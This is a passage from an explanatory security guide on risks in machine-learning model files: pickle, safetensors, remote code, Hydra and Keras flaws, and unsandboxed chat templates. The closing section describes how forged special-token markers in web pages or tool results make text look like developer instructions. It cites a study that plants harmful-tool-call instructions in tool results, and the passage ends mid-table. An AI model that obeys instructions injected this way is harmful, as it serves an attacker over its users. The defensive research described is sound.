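Before making safetensors a default, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI had Trail of Bits examine the library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023 to find out whether a file could run code or crash the program, and whether the specification was precise enough for different parsers to agree. According to *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), they reviewed the main code, written in Rust, and the part that connects it to Python. They ran tools that look for common mistakes, and wrote tests that saved random arrays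 and checked that loading returned the same ones.

They reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity. The most notable was that the library didn't compare the last offset with the amount of data in the file, although it did require each array to start where the previous one ended. If there was too little data, the program crashed when it used the array. If there was too much, the file loaded normally, so somebody could append a model in another format and produce a file that two programs would load as different models. To demonstrate this, the consultants published their report as a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive, with four such files inside.

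The other two medium findings were a size calculation that could wrap round, as described above, and a shortage of tests with malformed files. A low-severity finding about duplicate names in the header may matter more to anyone who checks models for others. Hugging Face's parser rejects a header that lists the same name twice, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry and some other parsers keep the first. Two implementations could load different weights from the same file, so a check made with one would be of little use to people who load the file with the other.

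The consultants found no way for a safetensors file to run code. They rated the library's arithmetic and data handling as weak but its memory safety as strong, because it is written in Rust, which stops a program that tries to read outside an array. Missing checks in the library therefore mostly led to crashes, whereas in PyTorch's restricted pickle loader they could corrupt memory.

Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings by late April. The tenth concerned arrays with no elements, which safetensors has to accept because PyTorch produces them. The loader now rejects extra data and sizes that overflow. Some fixes changed only the documentation. For example, the specification now forbids duplicate names, with a warning that some parsers may not enforce the rule. The consultants also suggested replacing JSON with a simpler binary header and starting each file with a signature and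 a version number, but the current specification does neither.

The audit was short, at two person-weeks, and covered one version of the code. Developers have since added number formats and faster loading paths that it couldn't have examined. The audit also didn't assess what the weights do, and a model trained to misbehave will load normally from a safetensors file.

### GGUF and ONNX

GGUF, released in August 2023, is a format for running finished models, especially language models. Each file begins with a signature, the letters GGUF, and a version number. According to the specification from ggml, the library GGUF was designed for, the file then contains metadata, descriptions of the arrays and the raw numbers. Each metadata entry has a label and a value of a declared type, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. There is no type for a function or class, so reading the container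 is as safe in principle as reading safetensors.

A GGUF file is supposed to contain everything needed to run the model, so the program that loads it has to act on the metadata. For instance, the entry `general.architecture` might be `llama`, and the program then picks the matching calculation from those its developers wrote. The file can only select from a fixed set, which counts as narrowed. But anyone may add new labels, so the specification can't determine what every program will do with every value. The file may also contain a chat template, which is a small program. A safetensors model needs much of the same information but usually keeps it in separate files beside the weights.

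ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, stores the calculation as well as the weights. The file lists operations, and the software that runs the model carries them out. A file's author can therefore use more operations than in GGUF, but far fewer than in pickle, which can call any function on the machine. Kellas and colleagues note that ONNX permits operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but they knew of no real attacks.

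### How much pickle is left

Two studies have counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, with very different results.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | Those created from July 2025 to June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads |
| Number examined | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% (929) |
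| Way of recognising pickle | File extension | File extension, then the hub's scan results or a test of the file |

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that pickle fell from 45% to 9% in a year. The first study measured existing models, and a model uploaded in 2021, before safetensors existed, stays in that count for as long as people download it. The second study measured new uploads and left out everything created before July 2025. Even if nobody uploaded another pickle file, the first figure would fall only slowly.

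The counting methods also differ. A file extension doesn't prove that a file contains pickle, so Qin and colleagues tested the files that had no valid scan result from the hub. This excluded 580 of their 10,125 suspects, or about 6%. False suspects therefore probably explain little of the gap between the two studies, unless they were much more common among older models. A proper comparison would apply one method to both groups and sort the repositories by year of creation.

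Still, the second figure is good evidence that most people who publish a popular model now do so without pickle. It may overstate dependence on pickle, because it counts any repository with a pickle file, even one that also offers safetensors. But the exceptions include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, one of them with 7.2 million downloads a month.

The existing stock of models matters more to someone downloading one today. In March 2025, 21% of the repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with pickle had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many programs would have chosen that safer file. The hub was also growing fast, and the number of repositories in the survey rose from 2,296 to 16,661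 over the same period. The increase in downloads therefore doesn't show that pickle's share was rising.

Estimates of how many models use safetensors are less reliable. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* repeats a figure of over 700,000 on Hugging Face as of 2025, which would be a substantial part of the 2.7 million models that Applegate and Kellas report for April 2026. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) mentions only "tens of thousands of models". Neither source explains how the models were counted.

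### Why publishers switched

Safetensors was also fast, which may have helped it spread, since people had long ignored warnings about pickle's safety. The header lists where each array is, so a computer that needs only part of a model can read just that part. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds instead of ten minutes. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that loading was around 100 times faster on ordinary processors. Both figures come from the format's promoters, and the advantage may now be smaller because PyTorch has since added an option to read arrays from its own files only when a program needs them.

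Defaults also helped safetensors spread, even among users who didn't care about speed or safety. In 2023, Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load language models, already defaulted to safetensors files if the user had installed the safetensors package. The developers then made that package part of the standard installation and planned to save new models in the format as well. A copy of Hugging Face's huggingface_hub code hosted by GeneNetwork lists pickle as a deprecated format for saving models, meaning that the developers intend to remove the option. Hugging Face also ran a bot that converted existing models, so publishers could offer safetensors files without converting the models themselves.

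In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and is responsible for governance, while Hugging Face's two maintainers still run the project day to day. The file format did not change.

PyTorch itself hasn't switched. Its documentation from May 2026 still describes pickle as the default for `torch.save` and `torch.load`. Since 2025, the part of PyTorch that saves the state of models trained across many machines has been able to read and write safetensors, although PyTorch said then that its support for checkpoints split between machines was limited. Hugging Face wrote in April 2026 that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that the core library might use safetensors too. A few months later, PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reported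 faster loading and new number formats for safetensors, but no change to PyTorch's default. By contrast, Posit (2023) announced that the next version of the torch library for R, a language for statistics, would save everything as safetensors.

### Converting an old file

Converting a pickle file requires loading it, with all the risks of loading pickle. In 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's own conversion script loaded the old file without restrictions, so a malicious model could take over the computer running the script. The script's documentation correctly described the new file as free of code but didn't warn about the risk of loading the old one. In response, Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

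A conversion service poses a further risk because it opens strangers' files and many people trust its output. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) reported such a weakness in Hugging Face's conversion bot. According to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*, an attacker could have used the bot to hijack other people's models. The bot would then have been a confused deputy, and the altered models could still have been valid safetensors files.

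The safest conversion is therefore one that nobody has to do. If the publisher offers a safetensors file, use that. Otherwise:

1. Start an isolated process with a current version of PyTorch, no network connection and no passwords. Copy the old file into it.
2. Load the file with `weights_only=True`. If the loader refuses, look at the names it objects to before approving any of them.
3. Take out the table of arrays, which some files keep inside a larger dictionary under the name `state_dict`, and leave the rest behind.
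4. Save the table as safetensors, load the new file and compare every array with the original.
5. Copy only the new file out. Load it into the model in a fresh process and try it on a few inputs with known results.

For a file that contains nothing but a table of arrays, steps 2 to 4 come to a few lines:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

old = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
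weights = {name: a.clone().contiguous() for name, a in old.items()}
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors")

new = load_file("model.safetensors")
assert old.keys() == new.keys()
assert all(torch.equal(old[name], new[name]) for name in old)
```

The code calls `clone` because PyTorch lets two names share the same stored numbers, which safetensors doesn't allow. Cloning gives each name its own copy, so the new file may be larger. The connection between the two arrays is also lost unless the model's code restores it, which matters if somebody trains the model further. Hugging Face's saving function instead keeps one copy and drops the other name, so comparing names will then show a harmless difference. Comparing values can also raise a false alarm, because safetensors permits the special value "not a number", which never equals itself.

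Some old files can only be loaded without restrictions. The comparison in step 4 then proves little, because code in the pickle could have changed the weights or interfered with the check. The new file is still safe to parse because its format can't store code, but its weights are no more trustworthy than the person who published the original.

Publishers often keep the old pickle file beside the safetensors file so that older programs still work. Which file a program loads depends on the library, its version and its settings, so someone who has checked the safetensors file may still end up running the pickle. Users can find programs that depend on the pickle by moving it out of the folder on their own machine, since those programs will then fail to load the model. Deleting the pickle from the hub protects people who download the current version, but it remains in the repository's history,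 where a program set to fetch an older version will still get it.

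## Deciding on code and configuration that come with a model

A program that loads a safetensors file still needs the model's calculation, which the publisher often supplies in the same repository, either as Python files or as settings that tell an installed library which classes to construct. Keras, another library for building models, can also store Python functions inside the model file. All three routes can let the publisher choose what runs on the user's machine, even if the weights are plain numbers. (So can a chat template.)

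### From a configuration entry to a Python file

The transformers library contains code for many architectures. An architecture is the calculation that uses a model's weights. A repository's `config.json` normally names one of these architectures and gives its dimensions. If the library doesn't have the architecture, the publisher can add an entry called `auto_map`. For an invented model called Heron, the file might look like this:

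```
{
  "model_type": "heron",
  "num_hidden_layers": 12,
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoModel": "modeling_heron.HeronModel"
  }
}
```

A user loads the model by calling `AutoModel.from_pretrained` with the repository's name. The library reads `config.json` and finds the entry for `AutoModel`, which contains the names of a Python file in the repository and a class in that file, separated by a dot. If the user has allowed remote code, the library downloads the file, imports it and constructs the class. Importing and constructing both run the publisher's code before the model has processed any input.

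Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows a longer form of the entry that begins with a repository name and two hyphens. With this form, the code can come from a different repository than the weights.

The user gives permission by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The default is `False`, according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, which advises changing it only for repositories the user trusts and whose code they have read. With the setting on, the publisher's files run with the user's full permissions, and the library doesn't restrict what they import or call.

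Publishers have a good reason to ask for this permission. A configuration file can only describe a model using parts the library already has, so researchers who invent a new way to represent the order of words must share the code for it, or every user would have to write it again. But the need may end once the library adds the new parts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the setting with the language model DeepSeek-R1, whose architecture transformers now includes. The library has grown from 40 architectures to over 400 in five years, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025). The release notes on NewReleases say that new versions will come out every week instead of every five weeks, so that users get support for new models sooner.

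### Custom code on five model hubs

Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom code is. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name loading libraries look for, such as one beginning with `modeling_`. They counted everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |
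| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | all 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | all 16 |

These counts may overstate how many models need custom code, because any repository with a file called `__init__.py` qualified. Adding the hubs' counts together could also include some models twice, since OpenCSG introduced a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other sites. Even so, custom code is routine on Hugging Face, where users created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025.

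The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. They collected 128,487 Python files and traced the calls from the files where loading starts, which left 67,009 files that could run during loading. They scanned these with Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, three programs that detect insecure code. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, CodeQL 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%.

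Most of these findings are weak evidence of danger. About 78% of Bandit's involved `assert`, an ordinary statement that checks an assumption. Another 11% involved passwords written into the code, but Bandit recognises passwords partly by variable names containing words such as "token", which in a language model usually means a fragment of text. Over 98% of CodeQL's findings were warnings about how programs compare secrets, possibly for the same reason. Semgrep's findings are more relevant, since about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialization. A fourth program, YARA, searched for known malicious patterns and flagged 7% of the repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics format.

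The study therefore documents a lot of careless code but no clear case of malware. For someone deciding whether to allow remote code, who wrote it matters more than whether it passes these checks, because a malicious publisher can write tidy code that passes them all.

Scanning a model doesn't answer that question either. PickleScan, ModelScan and two similar tools reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. Siddiq and colleagues explain that such tools mainly inspect saved objects. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning, while OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. None of the hubs fully isolated custom code during loading.

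### What a fixed revision guarantees

Publishers can change their code after a user has read it. By default, transformers fetches the version called `main`, which is usually whatever the publisher uploaded last. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends giving a specific commit hash, the identifier of one exact version of the repository:

```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "heron-lab/heron",
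    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="<full commit hash>",
)
```

If a program sets `revision` to a commit hash, an attacker who later takes over the publisher's account can't change which version the program requests. The setting also accepts a branch or tag name, but the publisher can move those to another version.

Pinning a version doesn't make it safe, and the pin covers only one repository. If `auto_map` points to a second repository, the user has to pin that one separately with `code_revision`. The pinned code may also download other files when it runs. Bandit's most common medium-severity finding on Hugging Face, with 3,803 instances, was code that downloads from the hub unsafely, typically without pinning a version. The user's installed packages can also change, as can the copy of the model on disk if somebody else can write to it.

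Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions and code changes about these settings. Some developers believed that fixing a revision also gave permission to run code, or that giving permission also fixed the revision. Others thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read metadata. The researchers had searched for the setting's name, so their sample can't show how common these mistakes are among users in general.

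### Code that ran with the setting off

Leaving `trust_remote_code` at `False` is meant to keep the repository's Python files from running, but several loading routes have failed to enforce it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a field in `config.json`, meant for the Transformers library's internal use, that could name another repository. Transformers then downloaded code from there and ran it without the user's permission. GitLab lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. SC Media gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the optional `kernels` package installed, and estimates 232 million downloads in the six months the flaw was active. That is an upper limit on exposure, because many downloads are automatic and a download count doesn't show who had the optional package.

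A second flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the model's `config.json` could set its own value for `trust_remote_code`. The library used that value when it loaded a nested part of the model, even if the user had set the option to `False`. The publisher could therefore grant a permission that only the user should give. Version 5.5.0 fixed this.

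Programs built on transformers can make the same mistake. vLLM, which runs language models on servers, did so at least three times:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) reports that one configuration class followed `auto_map` and ran the code it found with the setting off.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes a wider version of the problem at server startup, which lasted from version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0.
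- OSV lists a third flaw that survived both repairs. Code for particular models had `trust_remote_code=True` written into it, which overrode the user's choice.

These are implementation failures, like the one that let tar archives bypass PyTorch's restricted loader. The default is still useful, but the decision also depends on the version of every program involved. On a server that runs vLLM, updating transformers alone isn't enough.

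### Choosing what to do about remote code

The best choice is to avoid running the publisher's code. The user updates transformers, leaves `trust_remote_code` at `False` and tries to load the model with the library's own code. If that works, the library's maintainers have supplied the calculation and the publisher supplies only weights and settings. This sometimes means waiting a few weeks for the library to support the model. An old script that still contains `trust_remote_code=True` may go on running the publisher's copy after the library has its own, so old scripts need checking too.

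If the model is too new, the next choice is to pin the code to an exact commit and review every file that `auto_map` points to at that commit, along with every file those files import. Code for a model should mostly define layers and do arithmetic. It rarely needs to start another program, read passwords from the environment or contact a server. Reviewing makes sense for a few hundred lines from a known laboratory, but a careful attacker can hide something from a reader who isn't a specialist.

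Isolation limits the damage from anything the reviewer missed in the code. It takes more work to set up and, as with pickle, has to stay in place for as long as the model is in use. Someone who can't review the code should load the model only in isolation, or choose another model.

The clearest signs that a repository's configuration selects code are an `auto_map` entry, files ending in `.py`, the tag `custom_code`, and an error message with an instruction to set `trust_remote_code=True`. The repository's other JSON files need checking too, because they can select programs from the publisher that prepare text or images for the model.

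### Settings that name a class to construct

A repository without any Python files can still choose code if an installed library accepts names from its configuration. Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, has a function called `instantiate` for this purpose. It can read an entry like this one:

```
optimizer:
  _target_: torch.optim.Adam
  lr: 0.001
```

Hydra's `instantiate` function imports whatever `_target_` names and calls it with the other entries as arguments. This is the second design described earlier for a configuration file that chooses an optimiser by name. It works well when developers write their own settings, but using it on a stranger's settings is about as dangerous as loading a plain pickle file, because `instantiate` accepts functions as well as classes and can import them from outside the library that is loading the model.

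In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries passed settings from model files to this function without checking them:

- NVIDIA's NeMo, which handles speech and language models, read them from a file packed together with the weights. Over 700 models on Hugging Face use its format, and the flaw had probably existed since 2020.
- Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting, read them from `config.json`.
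- FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, read them from `config.json` or from the `__metadata__` entry of a safetensors file.

FlexTok shows most clearly how a package with safe weights can still be unsafe. The safetensors parser treated the metadata as plain text, as the format requires. FlexTok then decoded that text and passed it to Hydra, which called whatever the text named. Uni2TS also used only safetensors for its weights. In NeMo's case, PyTorch's restricted loader should have stopped a malicious pickle in the weights file, but it did not check the settings stored beside that file.

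Unit 42 reported these flaws to the developers in April 2025 and had found no attacks using them by that December. All three libraries now use approved lists. FlexTok's developers added theirs in June 2025 and Salesforce in July, while NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. NeMo compares each name with a list of permitted packages, then imports the target and checks that it is an expected class or comes from an expected module. The second check matters because Python code can often reach the same function under more than one name.

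Hydra's developers took a weaker approach and wrote a list of forbidden functions, which hadn't yet been released when Unit 42 published its report. Hydra compares names against the list without checking what they refer to, and Unit 42 considers the list trivial to evade. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone.

Like PyTorch's approved list, the lists in these three libraries reduce the risk but do not eliminate it, and users still need to install updates. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports another NeMo flaw, CVE-2025-33236, in which importing a malicious model runs code without a warning.

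It is hard to tell how many other libraries have the same problem. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra is safe if the settings come from the library's own developers, so these libraries are places to look for the problem, but they don't necessarily all have it.

A user can avoid the problem by constructing the model in their own code, with settings they typed in themselves, and loading only the arrays from the publisher's file. This removes the risk from the publisher's settings, but it requires knowing the architecture and is tedious for a large model. Otherwise, the user can review the configuration, which takes less work than reviewing remote code because a configuration file is usually short. The user updates the library, searches the settings for `_target_`, checks that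 every target is a class the model plausibly needs, and pins that version. Isolation is the better choice if the library passes names to `instantiate` without checking them against an approved list.

Palo Alto Networks also flags models whose metadata contains Hydra targets with suspicious code. Other libraries may use a different label, so any dotted name that looks like `package.module.function`, or any text that resembles Python, is worth checking. In a safetensors file, this text may be in the header, which Hugging Face didn't make easy to view as of January 2026.

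### Python functions inside Keras models

Keras builds a model from layers, each of which performs one step of the calculation. It saves the model as a `.keras` file, its current format, which is an archive containing the weights and a `config.json` that describes the layers. Most layers are standard, but a Lambda layer contains a Python function the developer wrote, such as one that divides each pixel's brightness by 255. Keras saves this function as bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs.

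Anyone who writes a Keras model file can include code in it as a function stored in a Lambda layer. Versions before 2.13 rebuilt these functions without a check, a flaw known as CVE-2024-3660. According to JFrog, a software security company, version 2.13 introduced a setting called `safe_mode`. It is on by default when a user loads a model, and it makes Keras stop with an error if it finds such a function.

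That check covered only one way for a model file to choose which code runs. *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the archive's `config.json` could name any Python module and function, along with arguments, and Keras would call the function even with safe mode on. This was the same problem as in Hydra, and it didn't require a Lambda layer. INCIBE lists versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.8.0 as vulnerable, while Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, which reproduces the Keras advisory, gives 3.9 as the first fixed version. Anyone with version 3.8 should assume they need to update.

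The repair didn't cover everything either. According to OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*, a flaw (CVE-2025-8747) still let a model file pass harmful arguments to Keras's own trusted functions and overwrite files on the user's machine, which in many cases leads to running code.

Two more flaws became public in September 2025. OSV (2025) reports that Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for files in its older `.h5` format, which it still reads so that old models keep working (CVE-2025-9905). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes a `.keras` file whose configuration could turn safe mode off before Keras reached a Lambda layer in the same file. As with LightGlue, the publisher's settings could override the user's protection.

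A later case involves Keras 3.14.0, where some functions that rebuild layers from a configuration, including `keras.layers.deserialize` and `keras.models.clone_model`, leave `safe_mode` unset if the program calls them outside the normal loading process. Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* reports that the check treated "unset" as if the user had turned safe mode off. A developer who knows only that safe mode is on by default could easily miss this.

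Safe mode is therefore worth keeping on, although it reduces the risk without removing it. The stored code is often avoidable. Keras has a standard layer that rescales pixels, so the publisher of the model above could replace the Lambda layer and save the file again. Or the user can define the layers in their own program and load only the weights, preferably from safetensors.

Review works less well for Lambda layers than for remote code because few people can read bytecode. The user would need the function's source code from the publisher, and could then use it in their own program instead of loading the stored version. If the file contains no Lambda layer, reviewing its `config.json` is more practical. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive, so the user can open the configuration without loading the model. Warning signs are the layer type `Lambda`, long strings of encoded text, and modules that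 don't belong to Keras. After the review, the user can record the file's checksum, a short value calculated from its contents, and check before each load that it hasn't changed.

Instructions to set `safe_mode=False` are another sign that the file contains code. If the user needs the model and can't replace the function, the setting belongs only in an isolated process with no access to passwords or the network. An `.h5` file from a stranger needs the same isolation unless the user has confirmed that their version of Keras enforces safe mode for that format.

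## Rendering templates written by someone else

A model repository with safetensors weights, no Python files and no class names in its settings can still contain a program that runs on the user's machine. This program, the chat template, generates the input text for a chat model. Publishers write it in Jinja2, a template language for Python.

### Inserting a name or evaluating it

A lending library might remind people about overdue books with this Jinja2 template:

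```
Dear {{ name }},
{% if days > 0 %}your book is {{ days }} days overdue.{% endif %}
```

The double braces hold expressions, as in the third configuration file above. The braces with percent signs hold logic, so the second line produces text only if `days` is greater than zero.

Suppose somebody registers under the name `{{ days }}`. The effect depends on how the developer's program passes the name to the engine:

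```
Template("Dear {{ name }},").render(name=name, days=3)
Template("Dear " + name + ",").render(days=3)
```

The first line passes the name as a value to a template that Jinja2 has already parsed, so the letter begins "Dear {{ days }},", which is odd but harmless. The second line pastes the name into the template before Jinja2 parses it, so the visitor's text becomes part of the program and the letter begins "Dear 3,". This is template injection, which CIRCL's *CWE-1336* defines as a failure to neutralise text that a template engine can interpret as expressions or other directives. The first line avoids it in the same way that a parameterised query avoids SQL injection.

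An expression in a Jinja2 template can reach much more than the values passed to the template. Every value in Python is an object, even a piece of text, and its attributes lead to other objects, such as its class. A Jinja2 expression can follow these attributes from one object to the next and call functions along the way. Unless it is restricted, a template that receives only a name can reach parts of Python that open files or start programs. Jinja2 also has variables, conditions and loops, so anyone who can write a template can write more or less any program.

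### Why each model ships a template

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, even in a chat. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that developers make a chat model by training a base model on conversations with markers, which are special tokens that show where a message begins or ends and who wrote it. Developers choose different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral was trained with a pair of markers around each user message, and Zephyr with a role marker before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Publishers therefore store a template with the tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens.

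Programs keep a conversation as a list of messages. Each has some content and a role, usually system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant (the model). Here is a simplified template for the invented Heron model, with variable names in place of the markers:

```
{% for message in messages %}
{{ marker[message.role] }}{{ message.content }}{{ end_marker }}
{% endfor %}
```

If the list contains the developer's instructions and a user's question, the loop runs twice. The first pass writes the marker that opens a system message, the instructions and an end marker. The second pass writes the marker that opens a user message, the question and another end marker. The program usually then adds the marker that opens an assistant message, because without it the model might continue the question instead of answering it.

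The messages are passed to the template as values, as the name was in the first version of the letter. The publisher is meant to write the template, so passing that as a value too would defeat its purpose. The template is a program, and somebody has to decide what it may do when it runs.

### Model files whose templates could run any code

The library llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models from Python, originally rendered chat templates without a sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, it took the template from the file's metadata while loading the model and used it to build the component that formats conversations, so the file's author could run code on the user's machine. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) dates the entry to 10 May 2024 and rates the severity 9.7 out of 10. Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as fixed.

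The GGUF parser worked correctly, but llama-cpp-python passed the parser's text output to a second interpreter, much as FlexTok did with safetensors metadata.

LiteLLM, a proxy server that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface, has had this problem twice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-387* (2026) reports that the first flaw, CVE-2024-2952, involved a template in a model's `tokenizer_config.json`. The second became public in April 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-XQMJ-J6MV-4862* (2026) describes a function for testing prompts that rendered users' templates without a sandbox. Anyone with a valid key to the proxy could use the function to run code there, possibly exposing the keys that the proxy uses to call models. OSV's *CVE-2026-42203* lists versions from 1.80.5 up to but not including 1.83.7 as affected.

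The same month, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that SGLang, which runs models on servers, had nearly the same flaw as llama-cpp-python. SGLang's function for reranking (sorting documents by their relevance to a query) rendered a model's chat template without a sandbox. The template runs when a reranking request arrives, so a malicious model could load normally and do nothing suspicious until somebody used that function.

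MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the SGLang flaw a severity of 9.8. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers while preparing its report, but Halo Security says a patch is now available. MITRE's record identifies the affected code by commit instead of release number, so users have to check whether their copy includes the change.

vLLM's server let clients send their own chat template with a request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) reports that a template with nested loops could use up the processor or memory and make the server unresponsive. Blocking the template field wasn't enough, because a client could replace the template through another field. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until 0.11.0. OSV rates it 6.5, much lower than the others, because it could cause an outage but not expose or alter data.

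These mistakes are easy to make. Jinja2's ordinary environment suits templates that an application's own developers write, and developers may not notice that a chat template, which looks like one more setting, is a program written by someone else.

### What Jinja's sandbox forbids

Jinja2 comes with a restricted environment for templates from untrusted authors. Jinja's *Sandbox* illustrates it with a function that returns a greeting. A template may call the function, but trying to read the function's compiled code raises an error. By default, a template can't read any attribute whose name starts with an underscore, or certain other internal parts of Python objects. A stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which CERT/CC recommended for SGLang, also stops templates from changing lists, sets and dictionaries.

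| What a template tries to do | Ordinary environment | Sandbox | Immutable sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value the developer passed in | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Call a function the developer passed in | Allowed | Allowed unless marked unsafe | Allowed unless marked unsafe |
| Read Python's internal attributes | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Add an item to a list | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
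| Produce an enormous amount of text | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If a developer passes a template an object with a method that deletes a customer's account, the template can call that method unless the developer has marked it as unsafe. Jinja's documentation therefore advises passing only the data a template needs. It also recommends limiting processor time and memory, since a short template can generate a huge output.

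The sandbox has also had bugs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes one in Jinja's compiler that let an attacker run any Python code, even in the sandbox, if they controlled both a template's content and its filename. Programs that take a chat template from a metadata field usually render it as a string, without a filename from the publisher, so most of them probably didn't meet that condition. The bug affected versions 3.0.0 to 3.1.4 and was fixed in 3.1.5, before OSV's entry of July 2026. The same release fixed another sandbox escape, which GCVE lists as published in December 2024.

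A template in the sandbox can still run a program, but the program can reach much less. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, the sandbox depends on a lot of code being correct. It starts from a powerful language and has to block every route from a permitted object to a forbidden one.

The publisher of a template controls the prompt even if the sandbox is flawless. A chat template could leave out the developer's instructions or add others just by outputting text. Jinja's documentation warns that the engine doesn't interpret the text it produces, so a developer may have to restrict the output separately.

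### Notebook settings in a cluster manifest

Jupyter Enterprise Gateway mistakenly treated values as templates, as in the second "Dear" line. The gateway starts notebook kernels, the processes that run a notebook's code, on clusters of machines. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, it fills in a manifest, a file that describes what to start, with values from environment variables whose names begin with `KERNEL_`. OSV's *CVE-2026-44181* (2026) reports that the gateway evaluated any Jinja2 expressions in those variables.

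The flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0, because of the gateway's privileges. Notebook users can already run Python, but normally in a kernel. An expression in one of these variables ran in the gateway itself, which has a token for sending commands to Kubernetes. An attacker could therefore use the gateway as a confused deputy to read the cluster's secrets and start a process with enough privileges to take over the whole cluster.

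The flaw affected versions from 2.0.0rc2 until 3.3.0. Nobody needed these settings to contain expressions, so a sandbox would be the wrong tool. Passing each setting as a plain value fixes the template flaw, but the program still has to stop the value from adding lines to the manifest. The entry appeared in July 2026, the same month as an intrusion at Hugging Face that also involved a template flaw.

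### Markers inside a message

Even if a program sandboxes the template and passes every message as a value, a message can still alter the structure of the conversation. The template produces a single text, which then goes to the tokenizer. If a web page or a user's message contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer may convert them into the same token as a real marker. The outside text can then appear to end its own message and begin one from the developer.

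Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares this behaviour to SQL injection. Willison also shows two ways to encode the marker that opens an assistant message in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini:

| Tokenizer setting | Token numbers the model receives |
|---|---|
| Default | 32001 |
| `split_special_tokens=True` | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

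Both rows represent the same characters. The model's vocabulary reserves 32001 for the marker, while the six numbers in the second row represent fragments of ordinary text. The setting has been available in transformers since August 2023, but a developer can't apply it to the finished prompt because it would also break up the real markers.

The program therefore has to encode the markers and the messages separately before it joins them. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how to do this. The program adds the number for the opening marker, encodes the user's text on its own, and then adds the number for the closing marker. In Mistral's first format, the markers were ordinary text that users could type. In later versions they exist only as numbers that no text can produce, so a user's message cannot add a marker, just as a value passed through an SQL placeholder cannot add to the command.

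In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps models that read a tool's result and then decide which tool to use next. They put an instruction to call a harmful tool into the result, surrounded it with forged markers, and ran 400 such cases on each of four models. The table shows how often the models tried to call the harmful tool.

| Model | Forged markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Plain role labels, no markers |
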